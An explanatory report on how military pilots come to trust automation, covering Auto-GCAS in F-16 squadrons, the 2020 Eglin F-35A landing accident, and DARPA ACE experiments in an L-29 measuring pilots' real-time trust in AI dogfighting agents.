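In 2003, the Defense Secretary told the services to halve their accident rates. A Pentagon study found that fighters could meet this goal only with Auto-GCAS. According to Air Combat Command, the underlying research also estimated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. Final development testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure.

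### What the test pilots thought

Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots shortly before the system entered service. All had flown with it, and they had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. The pilots completed an online questionnaire and gave interviews, and the researchers also watched test missions and attended pilots' conferences and social events.

Eleven of the pilots used a graph to mark how their trust had changed relative to how capable they thought the system was. A diagonal line showed where the two would match. Most started below the line, trusting the system less than they thought its capability justified. With experience they moved towards the line but stayed slightly under it. Koltai and colleagues call this "healthy skepticism" and link it partly to test pilots' training. Because the graph relies on the pilots' own estimates of capability, it can't show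 whether their trust matched what the system could really do.

Although the pilots value being in control, most were comfortable with level 7 on the ten-level scale of automation, at which the computer acts and then informs the person. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers on the programme the same question. Four-fifths of them chose level 7, which was also the engineers' most common guess about what the pilots would choose.

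*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) used the test-pilot interviews to identify what had built trust. The main factor was the lack of false alarms. The pilots also valued the system's reliability, a display that showed when it was about to act, and a recovery similar to the one they would have flown themselves.

The interviews also revealed several sources of distrust. Some people cited an F-16 crash as evidence that the system didn't work, but that aircraft didn't have it. Some pilots who believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS had used another system with a similar name. A number of pilots thought Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but considered themselves too competent to need it. This attitude could lead a pilot to turn off a system they consider perfectly reliable.

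These 15 pilots had worked on the system for years and respected its engineers. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too positive. Squadron pilots had none of this experience when the system was installed in their aircraft.

### What happened in the squadrons

AFRL followed F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, reported on an online survey of 142 operational pilots. The survey asked about their attitudes to the system and measured several psychological factors. Trust was related to the pilots themselves, to what they had learned about the system and to the situation. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the field study year by year:

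| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Trust | Very variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high |

In the first year, trust was related to how well pilots thought the system performed, how useful they thought it was, and how far they expected automation to be perfect. Many pilots knew little about the system. Early errors caused uncertainty, and it mattered whether pilots had enough technical information to understand the cause. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, found that attributing faults to hardware was one factor in how trust developed. This makes sense because a broken part can be replaced, while faulty logic would be present in every aircraft.

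Rules also varied between units. Some units flew with the system off, and some turned it off for formation flying or checking another aircraft for battle damage. Turning it off near other aircraft was not necessarily a sign of poorly calibrated trust, because a sudden 5 g pull could cause a collision.

A save in May 2016 did much to change opinion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* and Air Force Reserve Command recount that a student pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training flight with the Arizona Air National Guard. The aircraft fell from about 17,000 feet. According to Fighter Sweep, the recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, and less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and full recovery. By the calculation above, an aircraft at that speed in a 60-degree dive would lose about 4,700 feet while pulling out, more than half the height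 at which the recovery began.

Lyons describes the video of this save as the tipping point. By the third year the video was well known, and another save, of a student and instructor together, had strengthened its effect. Pilots had also been practising with a related function that flies the recovery on request, so they could learn how the manoeuvre felt without nearly crashing.

Nuisance activations continued, and in the second year pilots became concerned about a kind that the designers hadn't anticipated. Engineers had a fix on the way by the third year. Trust still rose, and Lyons suggests this was because pilots could understand and predict the problem and had some control over it. Most activations can't have been credited saves, since about a third of pilots had experienced an activation by the third year and AFRL later counted only 11 aircraft saved. Yet Ho and colleagues had already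 found, to their surprise, that activations did not hurt the system's reputation. Pilots therefore seem to tolerate some unwanted activations if they understand the cause.

The field study is stronger evidence than the interviews with test pilots, because its pilots hadn't helped to build the system. But the saves, the videos, better training and direct experience all increased together, so the study can't separate their effects. The number of pilots taking part also fell by more than a third, so some of the rise in trust could reflect which pilots were still answering.

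*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors toward the Automatic Ground* (2019) used survey data from 142 F-16 pilots to study factors associated with use of the system. Pilots who found it useful were much more likely to report using it. Ease of use was more weakly associated with how useful they found it. This supports the idea that pilots need to know why the system is there, though a survey can't show that finding it useful caused them to use it.

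### The dilemma of the chevrons

When the computer detects a possible collision, two chevrons appear at the left and right of the head-up display. They move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when the automatic pull-up begins.

The chevrons make the system easier to predict. A pilot who sees them closing knows that a recovery is coming and can pull up first. But they also show how much margin is left, which a pilot can use to fly lower. In the 30-degree dive example, a pilot who now waits until two seconds before the last possible moment to pull out, instead of three, will be 125 m closer to the ground.

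Developmental test pilots generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while operational test pilots wanted them on. Three of the 15 pilots in Koltai's study said that having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably because of it. This is understandable, since pilots look for every advantage in combat, but the designers assumed that pilots would go on flying as they had before.

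Squadron pilots liked the chevrons from the first year. By the third year, units were using them in training and operations for strafing, in which a pilot dives at a target on the ground and fires the gun. This could be sensible, since a pilot concentrating on a target might lose track of the ground, but it could also lead pilots to treat the safety margin as a normal part of the attack.

Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to find out, comparing how low pilots flew in two groups, one with the chevrons and one without. Recordings of real flights from before and after the chevrons were introduced could also help. Without such data, leaving the chevrons on seems better, because hiding them would remove a useful cue while pilots would still know that the aircraft would recover automatically. That judgment would change if recordings showed that pilots were pulling out much later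 with the chevrons.

### Saves and failures

AFRL credits Auto-GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This is the latest official count, but it comes from an undated page, so the true total may be higher. Pilots outnumber aircraft by one, presumably because the student and instructor were in the same jet. The first credited save was over Syria, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*.

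AFRL also says that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes of this type. Koltai and colleagues describe the same figure as a design goal based on past accidents. The 11 saves alone can't confirm it, even if the system never failed in service, because a system that worked only 90 per cent of the time would still have about a 31 per cent chance of making 11 saves in a row. AFRL's page gives no count of crashes that occurred with the system working and switched on, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

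Some failures are easy to foresee, such as when the system is off or the pilot enters a dangerous dive too close to the ground. In the 30-degree example, an aircraft already below 210 m can't recover with a 5 g pull, however quickly the computer acts.

People sometimes count a crash as an Auto-GCAS failure when the aircraft did not have the system. In 2001, Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and the photographer Judson Brohmer died when their F-16 hit the ground. The jet did not have Auto-GCAS, which a later commander of George's squadron said could have saved them.

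### Moving the system to other aircraft

Installation of the system on the F-35A began in 2019, seven years earlier than planned, according to Fliegerweb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35*. NASA developed a more compact form of the terrain map so that the F-22 could use the technology.

Many F-16s took longer to get the system, partly because the original software needed compatible digital computers. After one of Taiwan's upgraded F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, its military asked the US Air Force's chief of staff to speed up installation. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the Americans released new flight-control software for testing in July. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that Israel's F-16s would soon get the system too. Teichmann's *Airmen work on the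 life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the US Air Force was still improving its own version in April 2026.

The same idea can easily go wrong in light civilian aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested a version that NASA had designed for general aviation. It prevented 98.5 per cent of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. They then used recorded position data from more than 8,000 ordinary flights to calculate when the system would have acted. On over 30 per cent of the flights, it would have taken control unnecessarily.

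None of these flights had the system aboard, and errors in the recorded heights caused some of the false activations. But many came from routine manoeuvres in light aircraft, such as touching down and taking off again, or practising emergency landings by descending towards a field. The software was meant to stay inactive near runways but sometimes failed to do so.

The two versions offer almost the same protection on paper, about 98 per cent. But a flying instructor who had to fight the civilian version for control on three flights out of ten would probably turn it off within a week. Hook and colleagues concluded that it needed further tuning. The F-16 designers had first set a limit on nuisance activations, then looked for as much protection as they could get within it.

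### How much of this applies to an agent

Pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS largely because it has only one goal and one manoeuvre, and controls the aircraft for just a few seconds. An agent that flies a whole mission has several goals and many possible actions, so most of the methods that worked for Auto-GCAS are harder to apply to it.

The nuisance budget depends on a last possible moment to avoid the ground, which engineers can calculate from the aircraft's speed, path and ability to turn. Pilots could fly towards the ground and show when they would act. Decisions about whether to attack, retreat or save fuel usually have no such moment, so two good pilots may reasonably disagree about whether an agent's turn was unnecessary.

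The "do not impede" requirement is also harder to meet when the agent is part of the mission. Auto-GCAS can mostly stay out of the way until the last second. An agent that waited that long would be useless, so its designers have to decide when the pilot's plan should override the agent's.

An agent's success is also harder to judge than Auto-GCAS's. The video of the unconscious student clearly shows that the system worked. If an agent breaks off an attack and comes home safely, the pilot can't easily tell whether it avoided a trap or wasted an opportunity. Practice also helps less with an agent, because its actions are harder to predict from experience. A pilot who has felt one Auto-GCAS recovery has a good idea of what the next will be like.

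Some of this approach carries over to AI agents. Designers can rank an agent's priorities openly, ask pilots to show in flight when they think an intervention is too early, and record unwanted actions as carefully as successes. A simple automatic recovery can also protect an aircraft from the agent flying it, and test crews used this kind of safety limit with the learned agents in the X-62A. But keeping an agent from hitting the ground doesn't give the pilot a reason to trust the agent's choice of target.

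## The F-35A landing accident at Eglin in 2020

Auto-GCAS takes the controls rarely and for a few seconds, but the F-35's flight-control software works throughout every flight. Like the F-16, the F-35 is a fly-by-wire aircraft. Pilots seldom have to think about the software, because the nose rises when they pull back on the stick and drops when they push it forward. On the night of 19 May 2020, an F-35A bounced while landing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The pilot pulled back to climb away, but the tail surfaces stayed in a position that pushed the nose down, and he ejected.

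The pilot was a qualified instructor leading two aircraft home from a training flight. He survived with a spinal compression injury and canopy fragments in his eye and arm. His aircraft, worth almost $176 million, rolled and burned. An Air Force Accident Investigation Board published its report on 30 September.

### From the approach to the ejection

The pilot approached the runway with "speed hold", which adjusts the engine to keep a chosen airspeed, set to 202 knots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Crash Corrective Measures Must Remain Secret, JPO Says* describes the setting itself as the mistake. But according to Air Force Times' *Eglin F-35 crash resulted from tired, distracted pilot and unresponsive tail glitch* (2020), 202 knots was normal at that stage. The pilot's error was leaving speed hold on when he should have slowed down to land, and landing with it on is prohibited.

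AVweb's *F-35 ‘Overwhelmed’ By Pilot Attempts To Save It* gives the normal values for speed and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air:

| | Normal landing | Eglin landing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at touchdown | 152 knots | 202 knots |
| Angle of attack | 13.2° | 5.2° |
| Wheels that touch first | Main wheels | Main and nose wheels almost together |

All three differences come from the speed. At a given angle of attack, lift grows with the square of airspeed, and

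(202 / 152)² ≈ 1.77

At 202 knots and the normal landing angle, the wing would produce 77 per cent more lift than the aircraft needed. So the pilot had to fly with the nose lower to descend, and nudge the stick forward to put the wheels on the runway.

The nose wheel hit hard and bounced, and the nose rose sharply. The pilot pushed the stick forward again, and the aircraft began to pitch up and down more and more violently. His stick movements were soon out of sync with its pitching. This can happen whenever there is a delay between a command and its effect. A push meant to stop the nose rising takes effect when the nose is already falling, and makes the next swing bigger.

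The rapid commands in opposite directions saturated the control software by demanding more than it could carry out in the time. The software moved the horizontal stabilisers, the tail surfaces that control pitch, to a nose-down position and kept them there. The pilot selected full afterburner and held the stick back to abandon the landing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the board found three seconds of these inputs too short to overcome the saturation. Feeling "confused, helpless and ignored", the pilot ejected about five seconds after the first touchdown.

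### What the board blamed

The board named two causes. One was the excessive landing speed. The other was the movement of the tail surfaces against the pilot's attempt to recover, which the Air Force attributed to a previously undiscovered anomaly in the control logic. The board also listed factors that had contributed significantly:

- landing with speed hold on, and using an alternative method of cross-checking the instruments
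- the misaligned helmet display
- the pilot's fatigue, which the board linked partly to the effort of breathing in an F-35
- gaps in his knowledge of the control logic, which simulator training had made worse

The helmet display helps explain why an instructor didn't notice he was flying 50 knots too fast. The F-35 projects flight data onto the pilot's visor instead of a fixed head-up display, so the symbols have to line up with the outside world wherever the pilot looks. That night the symbols were too low, which made the aircraft seem to be heading for the ground short of the runway, so the pilot flew too high. The display conflicted with the instrument landing system and his own view of the runway. To correct the error, he had to go against his instincts and aim at the unlit ground in front of the runway, which he called a "black abyss".

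The display also leaked a green glow around its symbols, which the pilot had to squint through even though he had turned the brightness down. Humidity made the glow worse. The board concluded that he had fixated on the faulty symbols and stopped checking airspeed and angle of attack. The distraction also kept him from switching on the approach power compensator, an automatic throttle mode for landing.

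The low nose was a sign of excess speed. But the pilot already knew that his display was wrong, which gave him another explanation for an odd-looking approach and may have made the sign easier to miss.

The evidence on fatigue is less certain. The pilot had been sleeping badly, and he was waiting to hear whether a colleague's COVID-19 test would put him in quarantine. He rated his usual mental fatigue in the F-35 as four out of ten and his fatigue that night as six, according to The War Zone's *All The Ways The F-35 Tried To Kill Its Pilot*. These are his own estimates, made after the crash, but many other F-35 pilots had reported feeling more tired than in their previous aircraft.

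The board connected this with the oxygen system, which supplies gas on demand as the pilot inhales. A NASA study published in November 2020 found that rapid changes in supply from one breath to the next forced pilots to keep adjusting how they breathed. A congressional aide quoted in The Hill's *House panel wants probe of F-35 breathing issues* said the Pentagon's F-35 office had "kind of discounted" the study because it used limited data and lacked the department's formal approval. None of this can show how much the breathing system affected this landing, particularly since poor sleep could have had the same effect.

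### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person acts on a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing. For example, an airline pilot might enter 3.3 into the autopilot to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees when the autopilot is in a mode where 3.3 means 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed, the aircraft would descend about four times as fast as the pilot intended.

Crews usually discover this kind of mistake when the aircraft does something unexpected, and seldom by reading the display that shows the mode. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* uses Sarter and Woods's investigations of airline cockpits, along with surveys and incident data, to examine whether such events were isolated glitches or evidence of deeper problems in cockpit automation.

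The speed hold at Eglin is a borderline case. The pilot had set it himself, and the board described him as too distracted to reach the step of slowing down, which is closer to forgetting than to a false belief. Still, the automation made forgetting easier, because it would hold 202 knots all the way to the runway without further action from him.

The bounce is a clearer example. When the F-35 senses weight on its wheels, the software biases the controls to keep the nose down. This makes sense when the aircraft is slowing after landing, but the pilot was trying to fly away. He expected pulling the stick to raise the nose, as it does in flight. Neither the flight manual nor the training syllabus described the bias. The board acknowledged that the control laws, the rules that translate stick movements into control-surface movements, had "too many sub-modes" to describe in course material. It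 still called the manuals and teaching deficient.

| What the pilot needed to know | Cues he had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft was still at 202 knots | Airspeed and angle-of-attack readings; a low nose | An audible warning |
| The helmet display was misaligned | Disagreement with the landing system and the view outside | A way to check alignment in the cockpit; practice with a misaligned display |
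| The software was holding the nose down | No response when he pulled back | A description in the manual; a simulator that behaved the same way |

The first row most supports blaming the pilot, since he could have seen what was wrong by glancing at the airspeed. In the last row, his only cue was the failure itself, which came with a few seconds left.

### A simulator that taught the wrong lesson

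In the simulator, F-35 pilots could land too fast, bounce hard and recover. Two members of the investigating team flew the simulator at the speed and angle of the Eglin landing, and both landed successfully. The real aircraft was much more sensitive in pitch than the simulator. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, confirmed the mismatch in its own report. Its engineers had not seen this sensitivity in piloted simulation or in their first attempts to reproduce the landing on a computer without a pilot.

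The board called the effect "negative learning", meaning that practice had prepared the pilot for an aircraft that behaved differently. In one respect this is worse than a gap in training, because the pilot may be confident in a response that doesn't work rather than unsure what to do. A pilot who has saved several bad landings in the simulator has good reason to try to save the next one, when it might be safer to stop trying to correct the pitch and abandon the landing at the first bounce.

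The board thought that without this training the pilot "might" have recovered. That caution seems right, since nobody can know what he would have done. He did try to abandon the landing, but only after the software had saturated. The mismatch also matters for learned agents, which engineers train largely in simulation.

Helmet training also had a gap. Crews practised landing with the display switched off, but their training did not emphasise landing with it misaligned. A pilot with a blank display knows to use other instruments, whereas a misaligned display still shows plausible information, so the pilot has to notice the error, work out its direction and resist following it. The Eglin pilot had experienced misalignment before, but never at night.

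### The pilot or the design

AVweb describes the bouncing as "pilot-induced porpoising". On this reading, the pilot broke a clear rule, didn't check his speed and then made the bouncing worse with his control inputs. The board's findings support most of this. The board named the landing speed as one of two causes, and the accident would almost certainly not have happened if he had landed at 152 knots.

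In The War Zone, Thomas Newdick puts more weight on the design, arguing that automation that makes a fighter easier to fly also makes it harder to understand when something goes wrong. The board's findings support this too, especially for the final seconds. Investigators learned that experienced F-35 instructors and test pilots were also unfamiliar with some details of the control logic. So a more diligent pilot could have avoided the fast landing, but probably could not have predicted what the tail would do after the bounce.

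The label "pilot-induced" is also slightly misleading, because this kind of oscillation depends on both the pilot and the aircraft. The same stick movements did not cause this problem in the simulator. Fitts and Jones made a similar objection to the term "pilot error" in 1947.

The board investigating a later accident ranked such findings differently. In October 2022, an F-35A crashed while landing at Hill Air Force Base in Utah. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Crashed Due to Computer Glitch Caused by Turbulence* reports that turbulence from the aircraft ahead disrupted the sensors that measure airflow. The software then calculated the wrong corrections and did not respond to the pilot's attempts to regain control. The pilot had been following about 3,600 feet behind the other aircraft, although the rules that evening required 9,000 feet. The board named the loss of control from the air-data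 errors as the cause and listed the pilot's spacing only as a contributing factor.

Both pilots broke a procedure, and in both cases the software did not respond as they expected. The difference in ranking may be reasonable, because flying through another aircraft's wake is common and usually harmless, while landing 50 knots too fast is neither. At Hill, the simulated aircraft did go out of control every time investigators repeated the events, so a more accurate simulator would not have been enough by itself. Someone would also have had to think of trying that combination of conditions before the crash.

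### What changed afterwards

The Eglin board did not discuss corrective actions in its report. On 23 November 2020 the F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the aircraft for the US services, said the details had to stay secret for operational security. Air & Space Forces Magazine called this unusual. The office said in general terms that it puts corrective actions into maintenance and production, and that the F-35 was safe to fly in the meantime. Pilots may have received new guidance or software, but outsiders can't tell whether the programme changed the control logic, the manual or the simulator.

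Pilots had reported the green glow in the helmet display since 2012. According to Janes (2020), the Pentagon's operational test office listed two serious deficiency reports about the glow as still open in its report for 2016, and the main worry was night landings on aircraft carriers. The glow came from the helmet's liquid-crystal display, which needs a backlight that stays on even where the picture should be black. In an OLED display, each pixel makes its own light and can switch off completely.

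The programme bought 124 OLED helmets for the Navy and Marine Corps, and 62 of them had arrived three months before the Eglin crash. The Air Force got none because it had not made them a priority. This was understandable because its pilots don't land on carriers, but the crash showed that the display's glow could also matter when a pilot lands on a dark runway.

Technical orders also existed to correct the alignment fault in the aircraft's helmet system, but nobody had classed them as urgent, and the work had to be done at a depot. The aircraft came from an early production batch and was the only one from that batch at Eglin.

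Less than eight months later, in January 2021, another Air Force instructor was supervising a student's night refuelling over Alaska when he had to tilt his head to see beneath the helmet's green glow. He became disoriented and lost sight of the tanker. Air Force Times' *F-35 helmets that fix green glow are on their way* (2021) reports that he used full afterburner and autopilot to escape, and left the autopilot on for several minutes after he felt normal again. Investigators recommended dimmer symbols and brighter tanker lights. In December 2021 the Air Force still had no OLED helmets, though the manufacturer expected OLED displays to be standard from 2023.

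In July 2021 a House subcommittee proposed requiring the Pentagon to investigate and correct the F-35's pilot breathing system, according to Air Force Times' *House panel demands another investigation into F-35 pilot breathing system problems* (2021).

### Written rules that a pilot could not foresee

Engineers had written rules for how the software in the Eglin aircraft should respond to the stick, the airspeed and the weight on the wheels. The software was not an agent and had not learned its behaviour. In principle, someone with the code and a full record of the landing could work out why the tail moved as it did.

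That did not help the pilot. He could have learned and applied a simple rule, such as the one behind an altitude hold, but the F-35 had too many rules for that, and their combined effect depended on the timing of several stick movements within a few seconds. His trust in the controls was based on a long record of normal flights and on simulator landings that misrepresented how the aircraft would behave.

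This was one accident in a fleet that had flown more than 335,000 hours by November 2020, so it is poor evidence that F-35 pilots generally trust their controls too much. But it gives reason to doubt that pilots can predict what software will do just because people wrote its rules. Even with the crash data, Lockheed Martin's engineers failed to reproduce the landing at first.

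## Measuring pilots' trust in flight: the L-29 experiments

Most of the evidence about pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS came from surveys and interviews conducted long after the flights. These methods reveal little about a doubt that lasted four seconds in the middle of a turn. Starting in 2020, researchers at the University of Iowa and several companies tried to measure pilots' trust during flight. They used the L-29, an old two-seat jet trainer, and made it appear that an AI was flying it through a dogfight.

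### What DARPA wanted to know

The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA began in 2019. DARPA's *ACE* describes a pilot commanding a wider battle while the pilot's own aircraft, and the uncrewed ones with it, fight individual engagements. The pilot may decide on strategy, targets and weapons, and the software handles the detailed manoeuvring. DARPA started with dogfights, which take place within visual range, because it wanted pilots to trust the software there before moving on to longer ranges.

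The arrangement only works if the pilot doesn't have to watch the AI constantly. Monitoring it throughout the fight leaves little attention for the wider battle, so the pilot gains little by letting it fly, but a pilot who never checks on it will miss the moment when it starts to lose. The programme therefore needed to know how much the pilot trusted the AI at a given moment, and whether that was too much or too little. SoarTech, a software company, led the first phase of this work, with support from Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, Collins Aerospace and Raytheon, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021).

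Dan Javorsek, the Air Force colonel who managed ACE in its early years, had another reason to look closely at the pilot. Air combat had one suitable test aircraft, the X-62A, and very few flight hours. Makers of self-driving cars, by contrast, have built up a record over hundreds of millions of miles, with a person ready to take over. Javorsek's *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022) cites an estimate that it takes 275 million miles to show that such a car is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. One method he describes is to divide the pilot's attention between commanding the mission and a partly automated dogfight, then track the pilot's eyes to see how the pilot splits the work. This provides more information from each flight hour, but only about the pilot, so it can't replace the missing record of the AI.

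### A safety pilot in front, an AI in name

Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* describes L-29 flights in which an AI generated the control inputs and a safety pilot in the front seat carried them out. To the evaluation pilot in the back, the AI appeared to be flying. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" method, after the man behind the curtain in the story. It lets them study how people react to a machine before connecting it to the controls.

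The evaluation pilot worked on a battle-management task and could take over from the AI. Sensors in the cockpit recorded the pilot's physical responses, head direction and eye movements. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the readings as "clues" to whether the pilot trusts the AI.

The pilots' behaviour is hard to interpret without knowing what they believed about the arrangement. Aerospace Testing International describes how the flight looked from the back seat, but not what the pilot sitting there was told. If pilots thought software was moving the controls, their behaviour could show how far they trusted software, but if they knew a qualified pilot was screening every input, they may have been trusting that person.

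The pilots came from the Air Force Test Pilot School, so they would have expected a safety pilot aboard an experimental jet, whoever or whatever they thought was flying it. The experiments therefore probably measured trust in the AI and the safety pilot together, which is likely higher than trust in the AI alone. A person in the loop may also have smoothed abrupt commands, making the AI's flying feel more human than it was.

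Real flight still differs from a simulator because the back-seat pilot feels the g-forces, can become sick, and would be hurt in a crash. Trust, as Lee and See define it, requires some vulnerability, and the pilot is more vulnerable in a jet than in a simulator, even with a safety pilot aboard.

### Nine pilots and nine short fights

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) report the main published experiment in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. Its set-up matches that of the L-29 flights. Nine evaluation pilots took part in nine "vignettes", short scenes based on real operations. In each, the pilot managed a mission while monitoring an agent that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, estimated their workload in real time and recorded how well they did the mission task.

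They proposed three indicators of trust:

- disengagement, when the pilot takes control away from the agent
- the cross-check ratio, which reflects how much the pilot checks on the agent
- workload, measured from the pilot's body during the flight and not from a rating afterwards

Highland and colleagues computed all three during live flight and validated them against conventional trust questionnaires. They describe this as the first real-time measurement of its kind in realistic flight. They say the measured trust still has to be sorted into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. The signal is related to trust, but it cannot yet be used to warn pilots to rely on the agent less.

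Nine pilots is a small sample, however many vignettes each flew, because repeated flights by one pilot mostly add information about that pilot. As test pilots, they may also have been more sceptical of the agent than squadron pilots would be.

Questionnaires are also a problematic way to validate the indicators. Researchers measure behaviour partly because trust and reliance can differ. An indicator that always agreed with the questionnaire would only provide the same information faster, and when the two disagree, researchers can't tell from the questionnaire which is right.

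Disengagement looks like the simplest indicator, because the pilot either takes over or doesn't. ACE used "time per disengagement" as a major metric, by analogy with the miles per disengagement that developers of self-driving cars report. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent flies for an hour with each of two pilots and makes four dangerous mistakes each time. One pilot takes over six times, four of them for good reason. The other takes over twice and misses two of the mistakes. The scores are

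60 / 6 = 10 minutes and 60 / 2 = 30 minutes

The second pilot was in more danger, despite a score that looks three times better. Anyone using the score has to judge whether each takeover was necessary and look for times when the pilot should have taken over but didn't.

Nine short fights also can't show how trust develops over months. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flight-test data from 2021 to 2023 to study how trust in an aircraft's autonomy grows and declines. An indicator from the L-29 would be more convincing if it rose and fell in a similar pattern over a similar period.

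### Why a pilot looks outside

The cross-check ratio is based on the idea that a pilot who trusts the agent concentrates on the battle-management task, while one who doesn't keeps looking out of the window to see what the agent is doing. In its simplest form, the ratio is time spent checking divided by time spent on the task. If a pilot spends 30 seconds of a 90-second fight looking outside and 60 seconds on the task, the ratio is 0.5. If the same pilot spends 45 seconds on each with a different agent, the ratio is 1. The increase may mean that the pilot trusts the second agent less, but it doesn't prove it.

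But the second fight may simply have been closer. In a master's thesis from the same laboratory, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) studied how a pilot's workload changes with the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the demands of the task in the cockpit. If workload rises when an enemy is close behind, it would rise even for pilots who trust the agent completely. Two of the three indicators could then change together for a reason unrelated to trust.

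Gaze also depends on the job a pilot is doing. *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* (Dolan, 2026) describes research by Stasch, Hilla and Mack that distinguished the pilot flying from the pilot monitoring by eye movements alone. An evaluation pilot who has spent years flying fighters may keep scanning like the pilot in control, because that habit takes more than an afternoon to lose.

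Researchers don't agree on whether looking at something for longer indicates more trust or less. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, studied people supervising simulated drones and predicted that those with more trust would look at key parts of the display for longer. Yet they also treat accepting a recommendation without reading it as a sign of high trust, and stopping to check it as a sign of lower trust. Both could be true of different displays, so a long look can't be interpreted without knowing what the person is looking at and why.

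Participants in that study rated their trust from 1 to 5 about every 30 to 60 seconds, so the researchers could compare each stretch of eye movements with a rating. They recruited 31 people and kept 22. Six of the nine people excluded had reported trust that varied too little to divide into "low" and "high". Excluding them is reasonable when building a statistical model, but a warning system would need to detect pilots like these, whose trust doesn't change whatever the agent does.

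The possible reasons for looking outside do predict different patterns:

| Reason | When the pilot would look outside more |
|---|---|
| Distrust | After the agent makes a mistake; less after a run of good flying |
| Curiosity | On the first few flights, however well the agent flies |
| Nausea | After a long spell looking at a screen in a turning aircraft, whoever is flying |
| Habit | On every flight, including those with a trusted human at the controls |
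| The fight itself | When the enemy is close or hard to keep in sight, whoever is flying |

The L-29 is unusually well suited to separating the effect of trust on a pilot's gaze from the effects of turns, nausea and the enemy's position, because a safety pilot works the controls. The safety pilot could fly the same manoeuvres twice, and the researchers could tell the back-seat pilot that the AI was choosing them on one flight and the safety pilot on the other. The other factors would be nearly the same on both flights, so a consistent difference in gaze would come mostly from who the back-seat pilot believed was choosing the manoeuvres. The researchers would have to vary which flight came first, mislead the pilots on some flights and tell them afterwards.

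That comparison would not separate curiosity from distrust, since a new AI is more interesting than a colleague. A deliberate mistake late in the series, once the novelty has worn off, would help. If the pilot then starts looking outside again and keeps doing so through several minutes of good flying, distrust is the better explanation. Pilots could also rate their nausea after each vignette, which would take a few seconds. Without controls like these, a high cross-check ratio is fairly weak evidence of why the pilot is looking outside.

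### When trust is wrong

A perfect measure of trust would still not show whether the pilot trusted the agent too much. For that, Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, borrows a definition from the researchers Okamura and Yamada that uses three probabilities:

- *P*auto, the chance that the agent will succeed at the task
- *P*man, the chance that the person would succeed by doing it manually
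- *P*trust, the person's own estimate of *P*auto

Over-trust means that the pilot thinks the agent is the better fighter when the pilot is actually better (*P*trust > *P*man > *P*auto). Under-trust is the reverse (*P*trust < *P*man < *P*auto).

Suppose the pilot would win 70 per cent of fights from a given position and the agent would win 60 per cent. A pilot who estimates the agent's chances at 80 per cent is over-trusting it and will leave it in control when it would be better to take over. A pilot who estimates them at 30 per cent badly underestimates the agent but still makes the right choice. Under the definition, only errors that change the decision count, so this pilot's trust is not at fault. This is practical in a cockpit, although the second pilot's low estimate will lead to the wrong choice once the agent becomes better than the pilot.

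In ACE, *P*man may be the hardest of the three to determine, because it can change within seconds. A pilot who would win 70 per cent of fights with full attention might win only half after looking up from a map with no idea where the enemy is. An agent that wins 60 per cent is worse than the pilot in the first case and better in the second, so whether the pilot *should* trust it depends partly on where the pilot has been looking.

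### Three cues in the helmet

SoarTech used interviews with pilots and earlier research to design three cues to help the pilot judge the agent. The cues appeared in a head-mounted display, alongside speed, altitude and heading, and stayed in view when the pilot looked elsewhere.

One cue used a marker pointing to O, N or D, for offensive, neutral or defensive, to show who had the advantage and which way the fight was moving. The agent made this assessment itself. Another cue gave the estimated chance of winning, so "W30: 75" meant a 75 per cent chance of a win in the next 30 seconds. This estimate was meant to come from a separate assessor that used the agent's past performance in similar situations. The last cue warned of coming manoeuvres with a symbol showing the direction and strength of a turn some seconds ahead, and a voice warning if the g would exceed a set level.

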